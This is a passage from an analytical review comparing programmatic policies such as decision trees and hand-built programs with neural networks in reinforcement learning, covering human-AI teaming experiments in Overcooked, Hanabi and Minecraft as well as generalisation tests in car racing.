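The node weights its "yes" branch by p and its "no" branch by 1 − p, and β sets how steep the curve is. The tree's output is a weighted mixture of all its leaves, so every threshold has a gradient.

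Take a single node with c = 0.5 and β = 10. If its "yes" leaf puts an onion on the counter with probability 0.9 and its "no" leaf does so with probability 0.2, then at x = 0.48 the value of p is 0.45, and the mixture is

0.45 · 0.9 + 0.55 · 0.2 = 0.515.

An agent that takes the more likely action will put the onion down. After training, researchers "harden" the tree by replacing each sigmoid with a yes-or-no test. Since x = 0.48 is below the threshold of 0.5, the "no" leaf alone now determines the action, and the agent keeps the onion. The soft tree switches actions at x = 0.471 and the hard tree at 0.5, so they choose different actions for any x in between. A larger tree can have a gap like this at every node.

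A steeper curve makes the gap smaller but weakens the gradient. With β = 100, the gap shrinks from 0.029 to 0.003. But at x = 0.6, the size of the slope with respect to c falls from about 2 to 0.005, so training would hardly move the threshold. A common compromise is to start with a gentle curve and steepen it during training.

The straight-through trick avoids the change in behaviour at the end, because the agent practises with the same program that it will use later. Each node uses the hard test while the agent is playing, but the algorithm uses the slope of the sigmoid to compute the gradient. At x = 0.48, for example, the node outputs exactly 0, while the gradient calculation uses a slope of about 2.5.

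The trick gives only an approximate slope, because it computes the slope of a different function. With β = 10, it gives about 0.27 for the one-rule program whose policy gradient was 0 when the true slope was 0.3. It also requires an estimate of what each action would have earned, including the one the agent did not take.

Neither method directly solves the problem of choosing which fact to test. One solution is to let each node test a weighted sum of all the inputs, because the sum has a gradient with respect to every weight. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, 2024) notes that one existing language of differentiable programs is equivalent to decision trees of this kind. But a weighted sum of 20 facts is hard to read, and keeping only the largest weight changes the policy again.

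*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) avoids copying a teacher because copying works badly when a tree can't approximate the teacher. Its method, CUSTARD, adds tests such as "is x above 0.5?" to the agent's possible actions. A neural network learns which test to run next and when to stop testing and act. The network's decisions depend only on the test results, so researchers can write them out as an ordinary tree without hardening. This makes learning harder, since the agent has to learn which tests to run as well as what to do.

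### Searching by trial and error

Search algorithms don't need a gradient at all, only a way to score a program. KnowPC's genetic algorithm combines parts of good programs. Monte Carlo tree search instead builds a program one piece at a time. It completes each unfinished program at random, scores the result and keeps a record of which first pieces tend to lead to good scores. A common rule is to continue with the piece that has the highest value of

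average score + k · √(ln N / n),

where N is the total number of trials, n is the number that used this piece, and k controls how much the search explores. Suppose one opening condition has averaged 40 points over 50 trials and another has averaged 35 over ten. With k = 20, their values are about 45.7 and 47.8, so the search tries the second condition again even though its average is lower. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, mention a 2024 method that used this kind of search to write programs for traffic signals.

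Other researchers tried to make the space of programs smoother. LEAPS, from 2021, trains a neural network to turn programs into lists of numbers and back, and to give similar lists to programs that behave alike. To search, it makes copies of a starting list with random noise added, turns each copy into a program, runs the programs, and moves to the average of the best lists. HPRL, from 2023, extends the method by combining several programs, so it can produce programs longer than those the network was trained on.

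Carvalho and colleagues doubted that this made the search easier. The score still depends on running a program, so the new space also has no gradient, and it still has many dimensions. They compared LEAPS and HPRL with plain hill climbing over source code on the same ten tasks for the simulated robot Karel. The hill climbing works much like the search in LLM-GS, but it starts from a random program instead of a language model's draft, and stops when no altered copy scores higher.

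Hill climbing matched or beat both methods on every task, without first training a network. Carvalho and colleagues ran hill climbing over both source code and the learned space, to separate the effect of the space from that of the algorithm. Searches over source code were at least as likely to reach a given score, and often much more likely, because they got stuck less often. Small edits to the source code also preserved a program's behaviour about as well as small steps in the learned space did, although LEAPS had trained its network for this purpose.

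These results weaken the case for learned program spaces but are fairly encouraging for programs themselves. Earlier work had found the Karel tasks difficult for neural agents, yet hill climbing, one of the simplest search algorithms, beat the best methods available. It still has limits, though, and failed on DoorKey in Liu and colleagues' tests.

### A comparison with equal practice

Most comparisons give the program and the network different amounts of practice or different actions to choose from. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu and colleagues come closer to a fair test. Their task is job-shop scheduling, where a factory must finish a set of jobs on several machines as early as possible. At each step, the policy chooses one of five standard rules of thumb, such as "shortest processing time first". It chooses based on five measurements, such as the share of machines that are free.

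The ProRL method searches over program structures by hill climbing and, for each structure, finds good numerical parameters by Bayesian optimisation. The neural agent used PPO, a standard policy gradient method, to learn to choose among the same five rules. Both trained for 10,000 episodes (complete schedules) on each problem.

The table shows how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones, averaged over the eight problem sizes in each of two benchmarks, DMU and TA. It also shows the average training time.

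| Method | Episodes | DMU: excess time | TA: excess time | Training time (DMU / TA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (PPO) | 10,000 | 20.8% | 16.3% | 3,994 s / 4,603 s |
| ProRL | 100 | 18.4% | 13.4% | 51 s / 50 s |
| ProRL | 1,000 | 15.6% | 10.6% | 168 s / 166 s |
| ProRL | 10,000 | 13.4% | 9.0% | 1,317 s / 1,330 s |

With the same number of episodes, the programs produced better schedules than the network and took about a third as long. They were already ahead after 100 episodes. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because the reward arrives only when a schedule is complete. Gradient training requires assigning credit for that reward among many decisions, whereas ProRL only compares the final results of different programs.

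This explanation seems reasonable, but a late reward doesn't always favour search. Every schedule finishes eventually, so even a random program gets a useful score. Without its reasoner, KnowPC's search had no such score to start from.

Hu and colleagues also list published results for networks that build or improve a schedule directly instead of choosing among rules of thumb. The best of these beat ProRL on 13 of the 16 problem sizes, though they generally need powerful processors, and some try many candidate schedules for each new problem. In these tasks, none of which involved a partner, the program won when both methods had to use the same small set of actions, but usually lost to a network with more freedom and more computation.

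### When the partner changes too

When two agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the other is doing. If a chef learns to fetch dishes because its partner always carries onions, that policy becomes useless when the partner starts fetching dishes as well. Neural agents have this problem too. A common solution is to let the training algorithm see every agent's actions, while each agent acts only on its own observations during the game.

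The problem is probably worse for programs. A small gradient step usually changes a network's probabilities only slightly, so its partner has time to adjust, but changing one rule in a program can immediately change its behaviour in every state the rule covers.

Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *MAVIPER* that copying whole teams creates a different problem. They first extended VIPER with a version called IVIPER, which trains a tree for each agent separately while networks control the other agents. Each tree learns to play alongside networks but is later used with other trees, which make different mistakes. Even small errors add up across a team, so if three trees each copy their network correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time.

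MAVIPER grows the trees together:

1. The agents play with their current trees, and the algorithm records what the networks would have done.
2. It gives more weight to states where a bad action would cost an agent a lot, averaged over what the other agents might do.
3. It grows each tree by one level in turn.
4. Before adding a level, it predicts what all the finished trees would do in each state, and drops states where too few of them would match their networks.

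One agent's correct action may be useless if its teammates get theirs wrong, so step 4 focuses the trees on situations that the team can handle together.

Milani and colleagues tested this in a game where two defenders have to cover two targets, only one of which is real. An opponent tries to reach the real target but doesn't know which it is. Against a range of opponents, defenders with separately trained trees succeeded 33% of the time, while those with jointly grown trees succeeded about 77%. The defenders with separate trees both focused mostly on the real target. Those with joint trees usually covered one target each, which also made it harder for the opponent to guess which was real.

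Replacing a single agent was easier. When one agent used a MAVIPER tree with up to six levels and the others kept their networks, the team achieved more than 75% of its original performance in all three test environments. This is closer to working with a stranger, although the copied network had trained with these teammates. Growing trees together wouldn't help with a stranger, because the designer can't retrain the partner.

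MIXRTs, another method from 2022, avoids copying by using soft trees. Each agent has a soft tree with a memory, and a weighted sum combines the trees' estimates of how good each action is. The calculation is differentiable, so the team's shared reward can train all the trees at once. But the trees are smooth approximations of yes-or-no rules, and converting them into exact rules could disturb the agents' coordination.

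Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi built programs that imitate a neural network in *Imitation Learning of Logical Program Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The agents play a game in which they collect fruit, some of which two agents must pick up together. On the small grid where the network had trained, the programs averaged a reward of 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the network. When both agents used the same program instead of different ones, the reward fell on every grid tested. Eberhardinger and colleagues think the agents blocked each other more often because they tried to move to the same place. Two KnowPC chefs make a similar mistake when they both go to fetch a dish for the same soup.

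The programs were best when learned from 50 demonstrations by the network, and with too many demonstrations the method found no program at all. The programs were also less readable than one might expect, because each policy combines the votes of 25 logical formulas, and the example that Eberhardinger and colleagues print contains several checks that have no effect.

### Letting a program guide the networks

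Instead of optimising a program, one can write it by hand and train neural networks to carry it out. *E-MAPP* (Chang, Mu and colleagues, 2022) does this in a version of Overcooked where agents also have to chop ingredients, wash dishes and put out fires. The program lists the subtasks and marks which ones the agents might do at the same time. The networks check conditions, such as whether there is a fire, and choose the agents' moves.

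A separate component assigns subtasks to agents. For each subtask, it uses learned estimates of whether an agent can do it alone, whether the agent could do it with help, and how long it would take. If an agent can't reach an onion, for example, its teammate can earn a reward in training for bringing the onion within reach.

Chang and colleagues compared E-MAPP with agents that followed instructions in ordinary language and with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO that received no program. All the tests used kitchens the agents had not trained in. The table shows the percentage of tasks they completed.

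| Tasks | E-MAPP | Language instructions | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (one subtask) | 98.0 | 81.9 | 100.0 |
| Medium (two or three subtasks) | 97.5 | 48.1 | 65.7 |
| Hard (several dishes, with fires) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The program didn't help when there was only one thing to do, but it helped a lot on longer tasks. Some of this advantage came from the extra information about the task. But the agents with language instructions also received guidance and did much worse, so the program's structure seems to have mattered too. That comparison is from 2022, and a newer language model might follow the instructions better. When Chang and colleagues removed the information about which subtasks could happen at the same time, the completion rate on hard tasks fell from 56.3% to 48.8%.

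E-MAPP avoids the missing gradient because it doesn't have to learn the program. The program describes the task rather than the agents' full behaviour, so a person could read it to find out what has to happen next, but not which way an agent will walk, which the networks decide. The agents also train as a team under a shared task allocator, so the results don't show how well they would work with agents they hadn't trained with.

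### How large is the cost?

VIPER's trees matched their networks' scores in Pong and on the pole-balancing task, so Eberhardinger and colleagues go too far when they say that turning a network into a program always makes it perform worse. Performance fell by 4% on half-cheetah and 16% in the fruit game, and the racing programs took 13% to 45% longer per lap. Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they come from different tasks and measures. They suggest that a program can perform nearly as well as the network it copies if its language suits the task or if it can grow very large.

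A program found by direct search doesn't have to imitate a network, so it isn't limited to a network's score. KnowPC and ProRL both beat neural agents in some tests and trained quickly, but people had already supplied high-level actions that handled much of the task. The evidence therefore supports the claim that programs need more help from their designers, and that a network usually has the advantage when that help is missing or doesn't fit the task. It doesn't support the broader claim that programs score lower.

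Giving programs built-in help can distort their comparison with neural networks. KnowPC's programs choose whole tasks, called macro-actions, and leave the movement to a path-finding routine, while the neural agents in the same tests had to learn every step. A network given the same macro-actions might learn much faster and play better. In that case, some of KnowPC's advantage in training time and score would come from the macro-actions rather than from the use of programs.

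A fair test would train four agents in Overcooked: a program and a network that choose macro-actions, and a program and a network that choose single moves. Within each pair, the agents should have the same observations, rewards, practice partners and total computing time. That time has to include training the network if the program is copied from one, and the model's queries if a language model writes the program. Researchers should then compare how well the agents score when playing with unfamiliar partners, using programs of several sizes, because a program with 5,000 rules may play as well as a network without being any easier to understand.

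## Do people understand a programmatic partner, and does it help?

Advocates of programs expect people to play better with an agent they can read. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person can read the agent's policy.
2. The person understands it well enough to work out what follows from it.
3. This helps the person predict what the agent will do during play.
4. The team scores more because of these predictions.

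Knowing a partner's habits can affect how well a team scores. Paleja and colleagues describe two games in Coordination Ring with an agent that Carroll and colleagues had trained. In the first, the human put an ingredient on the middle counter for the agent to take. The agent froze for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored 0. In the second, both chefs walked clockwise and fetched their own ingredients, and the team scored 40. Paleja and colleagues played with the agent repeatedly to learn that it preferred this routine, and they might have learned it sooner from a readable policy.

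Most experiments test only part of the argument, and some leave out the first step, which is showing people the policy. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, don't describe showing their policy trees to the volunteers who played alongside them.

### Reading and editing a tree

The main experiment by Paleja and colleagues varies whether people see the policy and measures the team's score, but it doesn't measure what people understood or predicted.

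Paleja and colleagues had fifty people play Overcooked in two kitchens, with four rounds of 200 time steps in each. The first kitchen was Forced Coordination, and the second was Optional Collaboration, which they designed to reward sharing. In the second kitchen, a soup with both onions and tomatoes is worth 50 points, and a soup with one ingredient 30. Both chefs moved at the same time, so that a fast agent couldn't raise the score through speed alone. They assigned ten people to each of five conditions and told all participants to aim for the highest score in the fourth round.

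| Condition | Agent's policy | What happened after each round |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | The person saw the tree and could change it |
| Self-revision | Tree | The agent retrained for up to five minutes, and the person saw the resulting tree |
| Tree shown | Tree | The person saw the tree, which stayed the same |
| Tree hidden | Tree | The person took a break without seeing the tree |
| Network | Neural network | The person took a break |

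Paleja and colleagues trained each tree with the straight-through trick, alongside a second agent that stood in for the human. They started each tree with 256 leaves because large trees learned better than small ones, then pruned the trees to make them readable.

The pruning algorithm works down the tree from the top, tracking which values each fact can still have. If one test has established that the chef is holding an onion, a later test for the same fact can have only one result. The algorithm removes the branch the agent can never reach, so the tree gets smaller but behaves exactly as before. After pruning, the tree for Forced Coordination had two leaves and the one for Optional Collaboration had three. The two-leaf tree makes one test, and the result determines which of two sets of probabilities it uses to pick an errand at random.

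The network trained by Fictitious Co-Play with 96 frozen partners. In simulations with partners from training, it scored much higher than the trees.

| Kitchen | Tree | Network | Hand-written rule that shares ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 315 | 403 | not reported |
| Optional Collaboration | 171 | 295 | 408 |

The network also did best with people. In Forced Coordination, participants' highest scores were significantly better with the network than in any of the four tree conditions. In the final round of Optional Collaboration, the network significantly outscored every tree condition except editing. No condition came close to the 408 points of the hand-written rule.

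Seeing the tree gave no measurable benefit in either kitchen. Being able to edit it helped in Optional Collaboration, where editors scored significantly higher in the final round than people who could only look at the tree. In that kitchen, teams in the editing and self-revision conditions also improved significantly over the four rounds. In Forced Coordination, teams did not improve significantly in any condition, although in the last two rounds a few editors outscored everyone paired with the neural network.

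People who were familiar with decision trees improved more in Optional Collaboration and scored higher in the final round. Experience with video games made no significant difference. Usability scores for the editing interface averaged 58, with a standard deviation of 28. Some participants gave it scores above 75, which Paleja and colleagues count as good, and others gave it scores below 35, which they count as poor. Most of the participants studied engineering, so the general public would probably find the interface harder to use.

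### How much the missing gain tells us

Ten people per group is very few for detecting a difference. Suppose that seeing the tree raises the average score by d standard deviations. With n people in each of two groups, a standard test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the gain if

d ≈ 2.8 · √(2/n).

For n = 10, d is about 1.25, which would be a very large effect. A gain of half a standard deviation would still be worth having, but the test would detect it only about 20% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 63 people in each group. These figures are for a single comparison, and correcting for tests of several pairs of groups lowers the chance of detection further. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a huge benefit from seeing the tree, but it provides little evidence about a moderate one.

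The trees also left little to understand. A person might work out a policy with two or three leaves by playing with it for a few rounds, in which case the people who couldn't see the tree would soon have caught up. The remaining uncertainty came from the agent's random choice of errand, which no one can predict by reading the tree. If a leaf sends the chef for an onion half the time and for a dish the other half, someone who knows the tree by heart will still guess wrong half the time. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that trees without random choices might be easier to understand, but they couldn't train such trees to similar scores.

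The network's broader training could explain some or all of its lead over the trees, so the result doesn't show that networks are better partners in general. Each tree learned with one partner, while the network learned with 96 partners of varying skill. A fairer comparison would train a tree with the same 96 partners, or a network with only one.

The benefit of editing is also hard to interpret. People probably had to understand something about the tree to improve it, which supports the second step of the argument. But editing changes the agent, so the team may have scored more because the agent played better, not because the person could predict it. Pairing each edited agent with a new player who hadn't seen its tree could separate these explanations. If the new player scored as well as the editor, the gain would have come from the better policy.

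This would still be an advantage for programs, but a different one from what Gu and colleagues claim. The starting tree for Optional Collaboration was weak, and people could improve it between rounds by editing its tests and actions, which they couldn't have done with a network's weights.

### Predicting a partner while watching and while playing

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested prediction directly in an earlier pair of experiments, using the building game Minecraft. A person and a simulated robot had to complete a house with 89 parts. The robot gathered materials and made some of the parts, but only the person could build.

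The robot's policy consisted of two decision trees with four leaves each. The first inferred what the person was doing, and the second used this to choose the robot's next task. Paleja and colleagues designed the trees by hand and replaced the second with a different one as the house progressed.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched three games of about ten minutes each. In one game they saw no explanation of the robot's decisions. In another they saw a short phrase stating the current output of the trees, and in a third they saw the trees themselves, with the active branches highlighted. Every two minutes the game stopped for multiple-choice questions about three things:

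- what was happening in the game
- what the robot could do and which facts affected its decisions
- what it would do next, or would do if the facts were different

People answered the first set of questions about equally well in all three games, probably because they could always see both players' views. Both the phrase and the trees improved people's answers about how the robot made decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions compared with no explanation.

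This is good evidence for the second and third steps of the argument. People understood a readable policy and used it to predict the agent, at least when the policy was small and tidy and they had no other task.

The second experiment tested whether the same explanations helped people during play. Thirty people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house three times, once with each type of explanation. They thought they were working with three different robots, but the policy was always the same, so any difference in results between the explanations couldn't come from how the robot played.

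Paleja and colleagues divided the participants into 17 experts and 13 novices, based on how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with either no explanation or the trees. The trees did not make them significantly faster than no explanation did. Experts were slower with an explanation than without one, and slower with both trees than with only the one that chose the robot's task.

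The explanation that best helped people predict the robot didn't help them work with it. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the trees took up too much of the novices' attention. The experts may already have had a good idea of what a helpful robot would do, so looking at the explanation took time and helped them little.

These findings are less certain than those from the first experiment. Paleja and colleagues found the split between novices and experts in the data, and each group was small. They also measured prediction and teamwork in different people, because stopping a game to ask questions can disrupt it. So the results can't show whether the people who predicted the robot best also built the house fastest.

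People rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its trees. Those who saw only the tree that chose the robot's task also trusted the robot more. Gu and colleagues expect understanding to improve both trust and efficiency, but in this experiment the trees improved people's opinions of the robot and not their building times.

Distraction can't fully explain the missing benefit, though. In the Overcooked experiment, people studied the tree between rounds, when they had nothing else to focus on, and still didn't measurably benefit. The small groups and the tiny, partly random trees are more likely explanations for that result.

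### Preferences in Hanabi

Gu and colleagues support their claim about understanding by citing an experiment in which nobody read a policy. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play the card game Hanabi with two agents. SmartBot follows rules that a person wrote. The other was a neural network trained by Other-Play, a method designed to stop agents from relying on arbitrary conventions. Each person played three games with each agent without knowing which was which or seeing SmartBot's rules.

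Scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, felt they understood it better and thought it was the better player. Three people reached 24 out of 25 points in a game with the network. Over three games, their totals were 57, 68 and 70 with the network, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference.

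Experienced players disliked the network most, while novices rated the two agents about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations and knowing what a teammate should do in them, and that this fails with a partner that plays strangely. One player complained that the network threw away the information in a hint they had given it.

SmartBot uses conventions common among human players, so people could understand its behaviour without reading its code. The study therefore supports agents that behave in familiar ways, but it doesn't test whether a readable policy helps. Its equal scores provide no evidence for the fourth step of the argument.

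A later experiment suggests that people didn't prefer SmartBot simply because it follows rules. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports on 241 people who each played Hanabi with two of eight agents. Participants gave some of their highest ratings to neural networks trained by Off-Belief Learning, which bases an agent's play on what the cards and hints reveal instead of on conventions. Siu and colleagues conclude that people can prefer learned agents to rule-based ones.

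Players rated SmartBot and the Other-Play network similarly this time. Siu and colleagues say this largely supports the earlier study, but players in that study clearly preferred SmartBot. The difference may be due to the players, since about two thirds of those in the earlier study considered themselves experienced.

Players in the larger study could press a button when their partner made a questionable move. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent should have known the card was unplayable. Such moves were rare in games between agents. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the team's score explained only about 4% of the variation in people's ratings of their partners (calculated from the reported correlation of 0.203). People seem to judge a partner more by whether its moves make sense to them than by the team's score.

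*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaire scales for rating how cooperative a partner seems, using data from 409 people. In one of its studies, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent, and a network trained by playing with the rule-based agent. Such scales should make ratings easier to compare between studies, but someone can find a partner cooperative without being able to predict it.

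### Rules in plain language

People may not need to know an agent's whole policy to play better with it. In Hu and Sadigh's Hanabi experiment, people scored much higher when they had read a short instruction describing the agent's convention. This is the best evidence so far that knowing about a partner improves the score, but the experiment had only ten players, and it asked them how predictable the agent felt without testing whether they could predict its actions.

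Hu and Sadigh wrote the instruction themselves. Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, developed a way for agents to produce such rules from their own experience:

1. The agent practises the task for a while.
2. A language model compares its best and worst attempts and writes a rule that might explain the difference.
3. The agent trains further, with the rule steering its choices.
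4. The process repeats, and the language model writes a new rule.

In one test, the agent learned to solve mazes in which some squares were coloured. A red square meant the best move was south, and a blue one meant north and then east. The final rules always included the meaning of red, and 60% of them included the meaning of blue.

Srivastava and colleagues then asked 50 students to solve a new maze with the same colour code. The students could see only the squares they had visited and the walls they had bumped into. One group had no help, one had a rule from the agent, and one had a picture of a similar maze with an arrow in every square showing the best move. The students with the rule needed the fewest steps and rated their help as more useful than the students with the picture rated theirs.

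The picture contained a complete policy for the other maze, but most of its arrows were useless in the new one. The rule contained little besides the part that still applied. A language model that followed only the final rules never solved the maze within the time limit, because the agent had also learned things the rules didn't describe. So a short, incomplete description can evidently be more useful to a person than a complete one. This fits the Minecraft results, where novices benefited from a phrase but not from the full trees.

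The students had no partner in the maze, so the rule helped them do the task rather than predict an agent. This was also true in a second experiment, in which 20 people rebuilt pictures of coloured shapes from a language model's descriptions. They were faster and more accurate when the model had followed a learned rule for describing the pictures, but they read only the descriptions, not the rule.

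A third experiment comes closer to teamwork. Twelve people described photographs of birds to an image generator so that it could recreate them. Half of the people had a learned rule, such as an instruction to describe the bird's colours accurately, and their descriptions led to significantly better matches in species and colour. From the rule, people could learn what information to give their partner, which is useful even if it doesn't help them predict what the partner will do. The result needs repeating because each group had only six people.

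### Measuring readability without people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have looked for substitutes. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) introduces a test called LINT. One language model explains a program in ordinary language, and another tries to rebuild the program from that explanation alone. If the two programs behave alike, the explanation must have captured what the original does.

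The second model might also write a similar program from general knowledge of games, without relying on the explanation. To check this, the researchers asked a language model to write a program for the same strategy game without giving it an explanation. They also tested obfuscated programs, which behave exactly like the originals but are deliberately hard to read. A good measure of readability should score these lower than the originals.

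LINT tests whether a program keeps its meaning when translated into words, which is close to the second step of the argument. But a language model can follow code that would overwhelm a person, so Hennes and colleagues' Rock-Paper-Scissors program, with its 32 predictors, might well pass. The score also depends on the models, so a program could score higher next year because they have improved, even if people find it no easier to read.

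Another possible target is simulatability, or how easily a person can work through a policy's calculations. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained small programs to imitate expert networks, then compared them using proxies for simulatability. No type of policy had the best trade-off between interpretability and performance on every task. A tree may suit one task and a formula another, so the claim that programs are more interpretable is too general.

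Programs of similar length can require very different amounts of work from a reader. Suppose the chef in the KnowPC program for Counter Circuit is holding soup and can reach the hatch. A reader who starts each rule by checking what the chef is holding can reject the first seven rules with one check each. The eighth rule takes two checks, for a total of nine simple checks.

The factory scheduling programs by Hu and colleagues look shorter but are much harder to work through. One of them has only two conditions, and the first is

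1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0.

The letters stand for five measurements of the factory. AM, for example, is the share of machines that are free, and ST describes how evenly the shortest remaining operation times are balanced. If all five measurements are 0.5, the sum is 0.235, and the program prioritizes the job with the most work remaining. If ST then rises to 0.7, the sum falls to −0.133, and the reader has to work out a second formula of the same kind. That formula comes to 0.307, and the program switches to the job with the fewest operations remaining, a change few people could predict without a calculator.

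Hu and colleagues call their programs human-understandable and show how ChatGPT-4.1 can explain this one. They also limit programs to a depth of four because large ones are hard for people to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) claims that people can explain and edit its programs, which also use tests that combine several facts. The range of usability scores in the Overcooked experiment is a reason for caution, since some people struggled even with trees of at most 16 leaves.

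Researchers could still use these substitutes to filter out unreadable programs before testing the rest with people. They would first have to check that the substitutes agree with human performance, for example by asking people to predict what high- and low-scoring programs will do.

### An experiment that would isolate understanding

To find out whether understanding a program improves teamwork, researchers need to keep the agent's policy the same and vary only what people know about it. The Minecraft experiment did this but measured prediction separately from teamwork, and a better experiment would measure both in the same people.

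Everyone could play in Coordination Ring with the same program, which should make no random choices. Before playing, four groups would each read a different text for the same amount of time.

| Group | What people read beforehand | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The agent's full program | Tests the main claim |
| Summary | A few sentences about the agent's habits | Shows whether people need the full program |
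| Cooking advice | Tips on making soup, with nothing about the agent | Controls for what a program teaches about the task |
| No information | An unrelated text | Shows how well people do without help |

The group given cooking advice matters because people who read a program for making soup can also learn from it how to make soup. Without this group, researchers could mistake better cooking for better understanding of the partner.

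The program would also have to include the agent's route, which KnowPC's rules leave out. Otherwise, people could understand every line and still bump into the agent.

After reading, everyone would watch short recordings of the agent and predict its next errand and direction. In many of these scenes, common sense should give the wrong answer. For example, a KnowPC chef fetches a new dish from the dispenser even when one is already on the counter. People would then play several rounds without interruption and take a similar test with new scenes. The second test would show whether those who hadn't read the program had caught up through practice.

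If people who read the program predicted the agent no better than those who read cooking advice, the argument would fail at the second or third step. If they predicted the agent better but didn't score higher, the argument would fail at the fourth step. If they scored higher without predicting better, the program would have helped in some other way, perhaps by giving them confidence.

Researchers could also repeat the experiment in Asymmetric Advantages, where the chefs work in separate areas and can't get in each other's way. If reading the program helps people by letting them predict their partner's actions, it should make less difference there.

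Each group would need many more than ten people. With 63 per group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two groups, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The four groups would total 252 people, only slightly more than Siu and colleagues recruited for their larger Hanabi study.

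## Do programs carry over better to new layouts and partners?

Gu and colleagues expect a program's stable logic to keep it working when its surroundings change, which could make it useful even if nobody reads it. KnowPC's lead over neural agents was much clearer in rearranged kitchens than in familiar kitchens with human proxies as partners.

Let J(π, ρ, m) be the average score of policy π with partner ρ in kitchen m. Changing ρ tests whether the agent can cope with a new partner's habits, and changing m tests whether it can do the same job when the layout changes. A policy can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a chef that can find the onions in any kitchen may still work badly with a new partner because it always walks clockwise.

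### What changes when a pot moves

Suppose a chef is holding a dish and facing a pot of finished soup, and someone moves the pot two cells to the right along the same counter.

KnowPC's program depends here on the chef holding a dish and a ready pot being within reach. Both are still true, so the program's inputs don't change and the same rule sends the chef to the ready pot. The path-finding routine works out the new route.

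A network usually receives the kitchen as a grid. In Gessler and colleagues' format, each cell has a list of numbers describing the fixed object and any food there. Moving the pot changes eight of these numbers.

| Input | Old cell | New cell |
|---|---|---|
| Pot here | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Wall or counter here | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Food here is cooked | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Number of onions here | 3 → 0 | 0 → 3 |

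The move also changes the correct actions. The network only had to choose "interact" before, but now it has to choose "right" twice, "up" to face the pot, and then "interact".

If the pot never moved during training, the network had no chance to learn this. In a simple network, the first layer multiplies each input x by a weight w, and the slope used to adjust that weight is

∂J/∂w = E [ δ · x ],

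where δ measures how much the result affects the score. The input "pot here" was always 0 for the new cell, so the slope was always 0 and the weight kept its random starting value. Moving the pot brings this untrained weight into use. Image-processing layers reduce the problem by applying the same weights to every cell. However, the network that Gessler and colleagues trained then flattens the results into one long list, and its next layer has separate weights for each position.

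So the program copes with the move because people chose conditions that don't mention positions and wrote a separate routine to handle positions. A rule that began "if there is a pot in the third cell of the top row" would also fail. A network that received KnowPC's conditions and chose among its macro-actions would have the same inputs before and after the move, so it would have to make the same choice. The main confound in comparing the two is that the program and the network differ in what they observe and which actions they can choose, as well as in how they make decisions.

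Leaving out positions also has a drawback. KnowPC's program can't detect when the pot has moved so far away that passing food across a counter would be quicker. If two pots are ready, moving one may change which is nearest, and the same rule will then send the chef to a different pot.

### Earlier comparisons, run again

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, investigated whether differences of this kind explain why programs seemed more robust in single-agent tasks. They re-examined four papers covering three tasks: car racing in the simulator TORCS, Karel's grid worlds, and getting a car out of a parking space. They are not opponents of programs, as one of them, Levi Lelis, also worked on the hill-climbing search that did well on the Karel tasks.

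In TORCS, the programs of Verma and colleagues could drive on tracks they hadn't trained on, while neural networks crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the networks crashed because they drove faster. They kept the networks' 29 sensors and changed only the reward, which at each moment is

β · v · cos θ − |v · sin θ| − v · |d|.

Here v is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the car's distance from the centre line. When the car points straight along the track, the reward simplifies to v · (β − |d|), so driving faster increases the reward only while |d| is less than β. The original reward used β = 1. Reducing β to 0.5 favours slowing down whenever the car can't stay near the centre.

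The table shows average lap times. The networks were trained with the cautious reward on G-Track-1 or Aalborg. The last column also shows how many of the networks that had learned their training track could complete each new one (calculated from the reported shares).

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
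| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

The new reward clearly helped, so the original crashes don't show that networks can't generalise. But speed can't be the whole explanation, because the program was faster than the cautious networks on G-Track-1 and still completed both new tracks in all three runs, while some of those networks failed. The networks were also hard to train. Only 13 of 30 learned to complete a lap of G-Track-1, and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg.

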